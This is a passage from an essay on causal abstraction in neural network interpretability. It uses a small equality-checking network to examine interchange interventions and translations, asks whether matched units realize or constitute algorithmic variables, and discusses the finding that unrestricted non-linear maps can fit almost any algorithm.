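| Same input, second pair copied from 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last two columns are the two routes in the equation, and they agree.

The network and the algorithm agree after every swap, and this can be shown without working through them all. There are 256 ways to swap B1, 256 ways to swap B2, and 4,096 ways to swap both from separate sources. But every swap leaves *s* and *t* at 0 or 1, with *s* = 0 exactly when B1 = 1 and *t* = 0 exactly when B2 = 1, so there are only four combinations of *s* and *t* to check. Y is 0 if *s* and *t* are equal and 0.01 if they are not, and C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 if they are not, so Y is 0 exactly when C is 1.

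The argument works only if we consider just the activations that some input produces. Suppose an experimenter forces both H1 and H2 to 1 while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, so the map in the table, if extended to this case, would give B1 = 1, and the algorithm's answer would be yes. But *s* is now 2, so Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network's answer is no. This doesn't count as a mismatch only because the map is undefined for (1, 1).

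Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build this restriction into their procedure. They define the map for a hidden cell only on activations that occur for some input, and map each of these activations to the value that the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. Beckers and Halpern require the maps to cover every possible value. The small network could meet their requirement if its hidden units could only be 0 or 1. The map would then be "B1 = 1 if both units are 0", which classifies (1, 1) as a mismatch, as the network does. The two maps agree on every activation that an input can produce, so no swap could show which is better.

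### An alignment that fails

G3 also seems a good candidate for B1. It equals *s*, so it is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. A researcher who only recorded activations could read B1 from this unit alone without error.

Suppose she aligns B1 with G3 instead of with H1 and H2, counting G3 = 0 as a match. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, G3 is 1. Setting it to 0 should have the same effect as setting B1 to 1 in the algorithm. B2 is already 1, so C should change from 0 to 1. But the second hidden row becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and Y rises from 0.01 to 1, which still gives the answer no.

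The intervention fails because G1 also depends on the first pair. G1 has already computed *s* − *t* = 1 from the first hidden row, so changing G3 doesn't affect it. H1 and H2 pass the test because all the information the rest of the network receives about the first pair goes through them, whereas G3 is only one of several units that receive that information.

Across all 256 pairings of a base with a source, this alignment predicts the right answer 160 times, an accuracy of 62.5%. That figure overstates how good the alignment is, because in half of the pairings the base and the source agree on whether the first pair matches, so the swap leaves G3 unchanged. In the other 128, the prediction is right only 32 times, namely when the first pair matches in the base and the second doesn't.

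The network doesn't need G3 or G4 when the objects are 0s and 1s. If an experimenter sets both units to 0, Y is the distance between *s* and *t*, and all sixteen answers stay correct. The two units matter when objects can have other values. Suppose the objects in one pair differ by 3 and those in the other differ by 1. Both pairs mismatch, so the answer should be yes, but the distance between *s* and *t* is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings the sum below 0, and the network correctly answers yes. The factor has to be slightly below 1 because, if it were exactly 1, the sum could never be positive and the network would always answer yes.

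So a state can carry information about a variable without playing that variable's role. Following earlier work by Harding, Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about it and the system uses that information in performing the task. Constructive abstraction is more specific about this use, since it requires that changing the state have the effects that changing the variable has in the algorithm. G3 has some influence on the output, but it does not meet this requirement for B1.

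Researchers rarely find a perfect match between a trained network and an algorithm, so they need to measure how close a match is. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate versions of abstraction by choosing a measure of similarity between two high-level states, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarize the results. Interchange intervention accuracy sets similarity to 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, then takes the average. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed in 2019 to use the largest error instead. If all errors count as the same size, this makes an alignment that fails on one of 256 swaps as bad as one that fails on 96.

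### The row without a counterpart

In the successful alignment, G1 to G4 belong to the leftover cell, so nothing in the algorithm corresponds to them, but they are still essential to the network's answers. If an experimenter sets G1 and G2 to 0, nothing positive remains in the sum for Y, so Y is 0 on every input and the network always answers that the two relations are the same.

This doesn't violate the definition, which only considers interventions on the cells that have counterparts. The algorithm leaves out the second row without contradicting anything about it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues break any alignment down into three operations, and the small network shows what each one does:

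1. Marginalization removes the leftover variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Without G1 to G4, the rule for Y refers only to the first hidden row, and nine variables remain.
2. Variable merge turns each cell into a single variable. H1 and H2 become one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and so do H3 and H4, which leaves seven variables.
3. Value merge puts different values together. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 0, and (0, 0) becomes 1. An output of 0 becomes yes and 0.01 becomes no.

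The result is the three-step algorithm. Marginalization keeps the second row's overall effect by including it in the new rule for Y, but leaves no way to intervene on the row. An algorithm can therefore be a constructive abstraction of a network even if it omits parts of the network that the answer depends on, which matters for whether a match identifies the network's parts.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect value merge to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecks because the target is crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, the state H1 = 1 and H2 = 0 includes detail that doesn't affect the network's answer, and B1 = 0 leaves that detail out.

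### Translations

In a trained network, a quantity the algorithm uses is often spread over many units, each of which also carries something else. Sorting the units into cells then doesn't isolate the quantity. The AND network described earlier had this problem, since its hidden units had the activations 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

A translation describes the state of a network in new variables, so that each old state corresponds to exactly one new state and vice versa. It loses no information, but it changes which quantities an experimenter can fix separately.

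In the AND network, a suitable translation is a rotation by 20 degrees. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two activations, the new variables are

$$v_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2, \quad v_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2.$$

Apart from rounding, *v*₁ equals *x*₁ and *v*₂ equals *x*₂. The swap that failed before now works. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the experimenter replaces *v*₁ and leaves *v*₂ alone, so both are 1. Converting back gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum, 1.88, is above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The earlier swap failed because it changed only one of the two activations.

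Fixing *v*₁ at 1 gives both hidden units new rules, 0.94 − 0.34*x*₂ and 0.34 + 0.94*x*₂, so their values still depend on the second input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call operations that turn old rules into new ones "interventionals". These include every way of changing a model's rules, so they single out sets of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions. In these sets, operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first.

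For example, someone can change the tens digit of 472 to 3 without affecting the other digits. She can change the tens and units digits in either order and get the same result, and changing the tens digit again overrides her earlier change. The digits can therefore serve as variables, even though the number is stored as one quantity. Flipping a bit is not this kind of change, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

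### Implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two ideas. They first translate the network into new variables, then sort those variables into cells and map each cell to a variable of the algorithm. If the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the translated network, they call it an "abstraction-under-translation" of the original network. Under their "No Computation without Abstraction" principle, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of that system.

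They see the principle as a precise version of the older idea that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed that it must be possible to divide the system into parts whose causal relations match those of a formal machine. Causal abstraction keeps the requirement about causal relations, but the parts it matches need not be individual units or even sets of units.

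Networks that have learned their weights need the allowance for translation. In the trained hierarchical equality network, researchers found no direct constructive abstraction that used sets of hidden units as variables, but rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal the three-step algorithm. The network with hand-picked weights needs no rotation, because its designers gave each comparison its own units.

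The principle leaves open whether implementation requires anything else. Some philosophers hold that a system computes only if its states represent something. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that, on that view, their condition could describe the "syntactic" side of implementation, and a separate "semantic" condition could cover what the states represent. They are inclined to accept abstraction-under-translation as an adequate account of implementation, though they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

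Researchers must also decide which translations to permit. Most work on language models assumes that linear ones, such as rotations, are enough. In the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that building this assumption into the theory would rule out meaningful structures. They prefer to allow any translation that gives separable variables and to test by experiment whether a particular choice is useful. But with no limits on the translation, almost any algorithm can be made to fit the network.

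## Whether the matched units make up the variable or realize it

The alignment that passed every swap assigns B1 to the units H1 and H2. One could say that the two units make up B1, as the valves and muscle of a heart make up its pumping, or that B1 is a less detailed description of what they do. Craver's criteria favour the second answer, but we have to apply them to one pair of items at a time, because people call several relations in the small network "lower-level".

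Craver does not discuss causal abstraction, and Geiger, Harding and Icard do not cite him, so the classification below extends his criteria to a case that neither work considers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more generally that existing philosophical frameworks can clear up conceptual confusion in the field. Povich makes a more closely related argument about psychological models in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*.

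### Four relations in one small network

A match is a relation between two models. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe implementation as a relationship between "two abstract objects" and hold that any precise claim about a physical system must start from a causal model of it. Realization holds between properties, so we have to ask how having the activations (1, 0) is related to being in a state that counts as B1 = 0.

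The same two units have both properties at the same moment. B1 can't change unless at least one activation changes, but the activations can change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while B1 stays at 0. That fits realization but not the relation between a component and a mechanism, because the activations of H1 and H2 fix the value of B1 without anything else having to work alongside them.

But supervenience is easy to satisfy, because every alignment map is a function of the activations, so any property it defines supervenes on them. "H1 is larger than H2" supervenes on the pair, as B1 does. The swaps add evidence about which properties affect the answer. The rest of the network responds the same way to (1, 0) and (0, 1) but differently to (0, 0), so the answer depends on whether the units are equal, not on which is larger.

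The pair also realizes only a fact about the inside of the network. If an experimenter copies (1, 0) into H1 and H2 while the input shows two circles, the units are unequal but the circles still match. Geiger, Harding and Icard would call this misrepresentation, and they require that a representation be able to misrepresent. If B1 stood for the fact that the two objects match, the pair would not realize that fact, because the fact could differ while the pair stayed the same.

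H1 is a part of the pair H1–H2. The sum of the two activations is an aggregate property of the pair, and the rest of the network receives only this sum, because both units feed the second hidden row with the same weights (1, −1, 1 and 0). B1 depends only on whether the sum is 0, so it does not change in proportion to the activations.

The incoming weights do differ, so H1 becomes active when the first object has the larger number and H2 when the second does. If an experimenter fixes H2 at 0, the network treats a circle followed by a square as a matching pair and gets four of its sixteen answers wrong. Giving H2 the same incoming weights as H1 makes the same four answers wrong. The arrangement of the units therefore matters for comparing two objects, though not for summing two given activations. On Craver's account, what counts as a component depends on which activity we want to explain. H1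 is a component of a very small mechanism if we want to explain the comparison of the first two objects, but it is one term in an aggregate if we want to explain the sum.

The pair of units is in turn a part of how the network gets from the four input values to the answer, which fits a level of mechanism. Fixing both units at 0 makes the answer wrong for all eight inputs whose first two values differ. The pair does not realize the answer, because it is (0, 0) for some inputs whose correct answer is yes and for some whose correct answer is no.

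Craver also suggests thinking of a component as a necessary member of a set of parts that is sufficient for the behaviour, although some other set might have been sufficient too. He adapts this idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. H1 and H2 meet this condition because they can't produce an answer alone, the network fails on half its inputs without them, and a network built differently might not need them. G3 and G4 meet it only when the objects can have more values, because the network can do without them when the objects are circles and squares.

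B1 is also a part of the algorithm, since it is one of the steps and fixing its value can change C. But "part" has a looser meaning here. Craver notes that the integers are part of the real numbers, but not in the way that a receptor is part of a synapse, since the receptor takes up some of the synapse's space and acts during some of the process. B1 has a place and a time only when some system runs the algorithm.

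| | Part | Whole |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | B1 | The three steps from A1–A4 to C |
| Network | H1 and H2 together | The thirteen units solving the task |

Each row of the table goes from a part to a whole. Each column contains two descriptions of the same thing, with the less detailed one on top. H1 alone has no column, because no variable of the algorithm corresponds to it.

People easily mix up the part-whole relation with realization. "H1 and H2 are part of the algorithm" could mean that they are part of a network that runs the algorithm, or that they realize a step that is part of the algorithm. Both statements are true, and each combines the two relations. Calling the units "lower-level" than the algorithm hides that two relations are involved.

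### One act under two descriptions

Statements of the test often seem to involve two interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts an abstraction as correct when changing something in the high-level description has the same effects as changing its counterpart in the network. It also includes an arrow from "Intervene at high level" to "Intervene at low level". The arrow stands for the abstraction map, but a reader could think it means that one level causes changes in the other.

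The experimenter intervenes on the network only once, by copying (1, 0) into H1 and H2. Given the alignment, copying those values is setting B1 to 0 in this network. She could also have set B1 to 0 by copying (0, 1), so "she set B1 to 0" describes the same act in less detail. Similarly, someone can pay ten euros with one ten-euro note or two fives. Handing over the notes is the payment, and doesn't cause a separate payment.

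She uses the algorithm to calculate what C should be. Even if she ran that calculation on a second computer, nothing would pass between that computer and the network. When the results agree, she has learned that the algorithm correctly predicts how the pair affects the output, but not that the pair affects B1 or that B1 affects the pair.

To test whether one thing causes another, an experimenter has to change the first and see how the second responds. Craver points out that nobody can change a property of a whole without changing the properties on which it supervenes. Suppose someone added B1 to the network's causal model as a fourteenth variable, with arrows from H1 and H2. The model would then allow an intervention that fixes B1 at 1 while the units stay at (1, 0), which would require the two units to be equal and unequal at the same time.

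If a property has several possible realizers, an experimenter can change the realizer without changing the property. Craver grants that this independence might allow the upward relation to be called causal, though he thinks "realization" or "identity" is a better term. The small network has this independence, since its units can change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without affecting B1. But because B1 stays the same, this change is no evidence that the units cause changes in B1.

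Craver takes an example of the mistake from Patricia Churchland. A cookbook apparently explained that a microwave oven excites the molecules in soup, which then rub together and heat it by friction. But the average energy of the moving molecules realizes the soup's temperature, so their motion doesn't have to produce heat as a further effect. Someone who says that the activations of H1 and H2 produce the value of B1 makes the same mistake.

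### What the match establishes

One could argue that a match shows only that the units realize the variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe the algorithms that researchers look for as "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details, and a simplification describes the same thing in less detail. The equation for exact transformation also compares states of two models without referring to parts and wholes.

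But the swaps show more than the equation requires. In 128 of the 256 swaps of B1, the first pair matches in either the base or the source but not both, and each of these swaps changes the network's answer. This is direct evidence that H1 and H2 matter to how the network solves the task, so "nothing more" is too strong.

A match can't show that each of the units helps to make up B1, because the test only intervenes on whole cells. Suppose we add a unit H5 to the first hidden row, give it outgoing weights of 0, and include it in the cell with H1 and H2. If the map ignores H5, the match is still perfect, although H5 contributes nothing.

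The definition of constructive abstraction does not forbid maps that ignore a unit, though a stricter definition could. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats the choice of functions that may legitimately aggregate low-level quantities into high-level variables as a separate research question.

The alignment has no counterpart for G1 and G2 in the second hidden row, although they are components by the same standards as H1 and H2. Without them, the network answers yes to everything, which is wrong for eight of the sixteen inputs. In normal operation, one of the two becomes active whenever the correct answer is no. A correct abstraction can therefore include an idle unit and omit working ones, so its cells are not a list of the network's components.

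A defender of the abstraction could reply that it does cover the second row, because the row carries out the rule that computes C from B1 and B2. Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) offers some support for this reply, since it defines a causal mechanism as a function that transforms some variables into others. By that definition, XNOR is the mechanism for C. The paper also says that faithful simplifications can serve as "mechanistic interpretations" of a network.

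Craver uses "mechanism" for parts that act and interact. The XNOR rule gives the correct output for each combination of B1 and B2, but it does not show that the network uses four units for this step, or that two of them are unnecessary for circles and squares. Inferring a mechanistic interpretation from a faithful abstraction is therefore sound under the definition in *Mechanistic?*, but requires more evidence under Craver's.

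The position that best fits the small network is that the match shows that the pair realizes B1. It also helps to show that the pair is a component in solving the task, but only with these premises:

1. The low-level model is true of a running system, in which H1 and H2 are parts that act at particular times.
2. The behaviour to be explained runs from the four inputs to the answer, and the pair acts between them.
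3. At least one swap of the pair changes the answer.
4. The network produces the inserted activations by itself while solving the task.

The experimenter needs to know the system's parts and choose the behaviour before she starts. The swaps can then show that the pair affects the answer. Since the inserted activations come from real inputs, she also knows that the network produces them without intervention.

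A unit can match a variable on every swap even if no swap changes the answer. Suppose the algorithm had an extra variable D that copied A1 but had no effect on C, and the network had an extra unit that copied X1 but had no outgoing connections. The unit would match D on every swap. It would realize D without being a component in solving the task.

Even with the four premises, the conclusion applies only to H1 and H2 as a group. To show that H1 is a component, the experimenter would have to intervene on H1 alone, an intervention with no counterpart in the algorithm. To call the group a level of mechanism rather than an aggregate, she would also need evidence that the arrangement of its parts matters. The small network passes both tests, since fixing H1 at 0 makes four answers wrong, and rewiring the connections to the second hidden row can change the answer.

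*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but says other frameworks are needed to complement it. One of its reasons is different: causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, which makes partial explanations hard to assess.

### When "constitute" means "realize"

The most serious objection to this verdict is that "constitute" often refers to realization by organized parts. Craver uses the word this way, for what all the components do together, and he admits that his usage differs from that of many metaphysicians. If we extend this usage to the pair H1 and H2, they constitute B1, and it seems wrong to deny that the match shows constitution.

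The objection is correct about the word "constitutes", so the conclusion should not depend on it. The match supports the claim that H1 and H2 together fix the value of B1, but not the claim that every unit in the cell contributes to that value. For example, H1, H2 and H5 together also fix the value, even though H5 is idle. A researcher can say that the cell "constitutes" the variable, as long as she doesn't infer that each unit in it is a component.

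She also shouldn't infer that B1 is at a higher level of mechanism than the pair. Povich defends the general principle behind this point, arguing that identifying what plays a functional role does not explain how it plays the role, and that implementation details belong to the same mechanistic level as the role. In his view, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf confuses Marr's levels with levels of mechanism by treating such details as lower-level.

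Povich cites Ronald Endicott's distinction between the "what" and the "how" of realization. In the small network, "H1 and H2 play the role of B1" identifies what realizes the variable. We have to move down to the individual units of the pair only when we explain how the pair realizes it. Each unit responds to a difference in one direction, and ReLU keeps a negative result in one unit from cancelling a positive result in the other.

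Povich relies on the subset account of realization, on which a functional description picks out some of the properties that a structural description picks out. "The activations are (1, 0)" specifies which unit is active and that the two are unequal, while "B1 is 0" specifies only that they are unequal. Gillett rejects the subset account and would count the way the two units make up B1 as realization. This would change the name of the relation in the left column of the table but not the bearer of B1, because the pair of units has both the activations and the property of being unequal.

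### Components without a neat location

Whether H1 and H2 can be called a component also depends on what counts as one. Povich adopts a permissive view, on which the entities in a mechanism don't need clear boundaries or a neat location. He cites Piccinini and Craver's *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) for the idea that any robustly detectable set of structural properties can be an entity in a mechanism.

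Biology offers some support for this view. A synapse consists of part of one neuron, part of another and the gap between them, so it is neither a cell nor a part of a single cell. Craver says the organized behaviour of these items unites them into one object, since the first neuron releases a chemical that crosses the gap and acts on the second.

On the permissive view, H1 and H2 can be a single component even though they aren't connected to each other. A stricter view might require a component to have a definite location. The pair in the small network could meet that requirement too, because it consists of two whole units. But when a trained network spreads a quantity over many units, those units might count as a component only on the permissive view. So the choice of view affects whether a matched set of units is a component in solving the task, but not whether it realizes the variable.

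Counting B1 as a component under the permissive view would not add another part to the network. B1 might seem to be a component in its own right because researchers can reliably detect whether H1 and H2 are equal, but "the pair" and "whatever has the value B1" would refer to the same component. B1 would therefore still not be a level of mechanism above the units.

Weiskopf objects that if components can be widely distributed, a mechanism's boundaries are harder to find, and the components' parts may be impossible to describe with available modelling techniques. Povich replies that brain imaging guided by psychological models can reduce these practical difficulties.

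In artificial networks, the difficulty is almost the reverse, because the requirement excludes very little if "detectable" only means that someone can record it. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that researchers can observe and change anything in these systems as long as the computations are feasible.

H1 and H3, for example, are as easy to record as H1 and H2. They are also relevant to the task, since fixing both at 0 makes six of the sixteen answers wrong. If being detectable and relevant is enough to make units a component, then H1 and H3 together form one, although no variable of the algorithm corresponds to them.

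Craver's account gives a reason to prefer H1 and H2. He notes that someone could divide his dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections, but biologists look for divisions at causal interfaces, between parts that work fairly independently. The first two objects affect the answer only through H1 and H2. H1 and H3 carry only some of the information about each pair, and H2 and H4 carry the rest to the second hidden row.

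## What happens when the matching may redraw the network's variables

H1 and H2 are easy to find because someone designed the small network around them. Training seldom produces a pair that is so easy to find. The network that learned hierarchical equality matched the three-step algorithm only after researchers rotated a layer's activations into new variables. A rotation is a mild change, but the definition of implementation allows any new variables, however strange. We learn less about the network's parts from a match when the variables are stranger.

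### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues called their method for finding the new variables distributed alignment search. Older methods tried one set of units after another, which can take a lot of computation, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out. Distributed alignment search starts with a rotation and improves it in small steps by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train networks.

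Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the equality experiment. Their network has three hidden layers of 16 units. Each object is a list of four numbers instead of a single 0 or 1, so an input has 16 numbers. After training on about a million examples, the network gave over 99% correct answers. The researchers then left its weights alone and searched each layer as follows:

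1. Rotate the layer's 16 activations, which gives 16 new numbers.
2. Assign some of the new numbers to B1 and others to B2.
3. Run a base and a source, and copy the source's numbers for B1 into the base.
4. Rotate back to ordinary activations and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to bring them closer.

They trained the rotation on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. Step 5 fits the rotation directly to the answers the algorithm predicts, but a rotation of 16 numbers has only 120 adjustable angles, far too few to memorize more than a million unrelated answers.

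The experimenter decides in advance how many new numbers each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many, by giving each new number a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it is swapped.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found perfect matches for a variable that recorded whether two objects were equal and for one that recorded whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". When they examined the matched parts of the layer, they found that the entailment variable broke down into smaller pieces that recorded which words were present, but the equality variable did not break down into records of the two objects. A match can therefore be perfect even when the network stores the items being compared as well as the result.

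After rotation, a match also may not pick out a separate part of the network for each variable. Each new number is a weighted sum of activations from across the layer, so B1 and B2 can both depend on the same 16 units. The layer can still realize both variables, much as one ball has both a speed and a direction, but then no units belong to B1 rather than B2.

### Whether linear maps are enough

Rotations are linear, which means every new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Like most language model researchers, neuroscientists often assume that linear maps are enough, because a later brain area could easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

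The evidence is mixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2024 experiment by Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the pattern's size. The same symbol at several positions therefore lay along one line, and no rotation separates those positions.

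In 2025, Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that they represent numbers on a helix. These shapes are consistent with the linear assumption, because a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, but they expected that researchers would have to deal with more complicated shapes, and cited two 2026 papers, by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues.

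Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with non-linear maps on the equality network. With rotations, accuracy for the three-step algorithm fell substantially in the third hidden layer, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The third layer may encode the two comparisons in a way that rotations miss, or perhaps a flexible enough map can produce the predicted answers whether or not the layer encodes them.

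### A circuit with an idle comparison

A small circuit shows how a translation could do this. Geiger, Harding and Icard call it M*. It solves the equality task with the same four inputs and three further variables:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
- C = D2

D2 computes the whole answer directly from the inputs, and C copies it. D1 compares the first pair, but no other variable uses the result. Forcing D1 to 0 or 1 therefore never changes C, whereas in the three-step algorithm every change to B1 changes C.

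Even so, a translation turns M* into the three-step algorithm. It sets B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2), and leaves the inputs and C unchanged. It loses no information, because D2 = XNOR(B1, B2).

| D1, D2 | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

In every row, C equals both D2 and XNOR(B1, B2), so both descriptions are correct. They differ in what counts as changing a single variable. To set B1 while B2 keeps following its own rule, an experimenter has to replace two rules in M*. Some of the new rules use XOR, which is the opposite of XNOR and gives 1 when its inputs differ.

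| Intervention in the algorithm | New rule for D1 | New rule for D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set B1 to 1 | Always 1 | XNOR(A3, A4) |
| Set B1 to 0 | Always 0 | XOR(A3, A4) |
| Set B2 to 1 | No change | XNOR(A1, A2) |
| Set B2 to 0 | No change | XOR(A1, A2) |

(The paper gives the rules in the first row as the way to set B1 to 0, but by its own translation they set B1 to 1.)

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the circuit has D1 = 0, D2 = 0 and C = 0. In the algorithm, B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. Setting B1 to 1 replaces D1 with 1 and D2 with XNOR(1, 1), which is also 1. C becomes 1, which matches the algorithm's output when B1 is set to 1.

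These operations combine properly. Once the experimenter has set B2 to 1, D2 no longer depends on A3 and A4, and setting B1 to 0 as well fixes D2 at 0. The opposite order gives the same result. M* therefore meets the formal conditions on interventions, even though D1 is idle.

As the first table shows, changing B1 while B2 stays the same always flips both D1 and D2, but C responds only to D2. Flipping D1 alone counts as flipping both B1 and B2, and their effects on C cancel out.

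### What realizes B1 in this circuit

D1 always has the same value as B1, so it passes the supervenience test. But it is not a component in solving the task, because it makes no difference to the answer. D2 does affect the answer, but it doesn't determine B1, since it is 1 whether both pairs match or neither does.

The pair D1 and D2 determines B1 and also affects the answer, but only because one member does the first and the other does the second. The same pair would also have to be the component for B2, so we would learn little about how the circuit is organized by treating it as the component for B1.

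Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that no set of states in M* can represent "the two shapes are the same". They appeal instead to the operation of replacing the rules to set B1 to 1. If the first two objects match, this operation leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged, and in that sense B1 is already 1.

An experimenter performs an operation on the circuit, so the operation can't be one of the circuit's parts. But being unaffected by the operation is a property of the whole circuit during a particular run, and the circuit has this property exactly when the first pair matches. B1 therefore has a realizer in a thin sense, but no part of the circuit performs the first comparison and produces a result that the rest of the circuit uses.

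### Any algorithm for any network

M* is one circuit with one convenient translation. Sutter and colleagues proved that translations of this kind exist very generally. If nothing restricts the translation, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
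2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, including swaps that use the results of earlier swaps. Researchers test the same kind of intervention in practice.

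Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. There are countably many possible texts and digital images. They also proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption. The fourth requires only a large enough network.

The proof works because activations are real numbers. Uncountably many activations are possible, but inputs and swaps produce only countably many, so almost all remain unused. The translation can give the unused ones any meaning the proof requires.

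The equality task with circles and squares has sixteen inputs, which we can number. If some layer of a network has different activations for each input, we can re-describe that layer with two new variables, *p*, which stands in for B1, and *q*, which is left over. We let both record the input's number, so input 3 gives *p* = 3 and *q* = 3. Since *p* identifies the whole input, it also determines whether the first pair matches.

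Swapping *p* from input 12 into a run on input 3 gives *p* = 12 and *q* = 3, a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. The translation must still map this combination to activations. Its designer works out what the algorithm would output if B1 came from input 12 and everything else from input 3, then picks unused activations that the rest of the network turns into that output.

For swaps of this one variable, she has to fill in 240 entries, one for each pairing of two different inputs. The translation is then a lookup table, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer. She can match a different algorithm by changing the entries.

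*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the leftover part of a layer in distributed alignment search as holding activity that doesn't matter for behaviour. In the lookup table, however, *q* matters a great deal, because the translation uses it to identify which input the rest of the run came from.

The earlier argument that H1 and H2 are a component assumed that the network produces the inserted activations by itself while solving the task. This construction also breaks that assumption, because its swaps put the layer into states chosen for the proof because no ordinary run produces them. Rotations can also create unnatural combinations, but they don't let us choose a new destination for each one.

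The theorem doesn't apply to the small network with hand-picked weights because that network violates the second assumption. Two circles and two squares both give H1 = 0 and H2 = 0. Consider an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable V and later compares V with the second object. Swapping a circle into V should leave a pair of circles matching but make a pair of squares mismatch. If the second pair is the same in both runs, the first hidden row is in the same state in both, so no translation of that row could give both results.

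### How the maps performed in experiments

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks, which translate activations into new variables and back without losing information.

The first tests used networks with random weights. On the equality task, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy in matching the three-step algorithm to the first hidden layer, even though the network had not been trained to compare anything.

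They also tested four small language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence about two people, say Juana and Kristi. If Kristi gives something away, the next name should be Juana. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names, and uses it to choose between them. With non-linear maps, randomly initialized models of all four sizes matched this algorithm with 100% accuracy.

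These scores can't show that the random models implement the algorithm, even under the loosest definition. When base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, so a model that can't do the task still gives wrong answers where the algorithm gives right ones. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the network solves the task. The high scores on ordinary swaps in the experiments came from the map's ability to steer the model's answers.

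A further experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The task was to decide whether "*a* and *b*, or *b* and *c*" is true, where *a*, *b* and *c* each record whether some pair of objects is equal. One algorithm computes "*a* and *b*" and "*b* and *c*", then combines them with "or". The other computes "*a* or *c*", then combines it with *b* using "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values.

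Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the steps of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to encode those of the second algorithm. With rotations, each network matched its own algorithm almost perfectly in that layer, but accuracy on the other algorithm was only about 75% for the first network and 65% for the second. With non-linear maps, both networks matched both algorithms almost perfectly, so the results no longer showed which algorithm each had been trained to encode.

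Geiger, Harding and Icard give a different impression of these experiments. They report that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the required operations, which even reversible networks with many layers could not learn. That is true of some cases:

- The maps failed for an algorithm that copies the first object before comparing anything. Accuracy stayed around 50%.
- For one of five training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, no map worked, though the model had learned the task. The researchers suspect that they had not trained the map well enough.
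- The two smallest of the four Pythia models matched less well after full training than they had with random weights.

In most of the other cases, the maps learned what they needed. The first failure may also reflect limited capacity. Accuracy never rose above 55% on the usual 1,280,000 training swaps, but it exceeded 99% when the map had only 1,000 swaps to fit. This suggests that the maps in the proof can be too complicated for a reversible network of that size.

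### Rocks and finite automata

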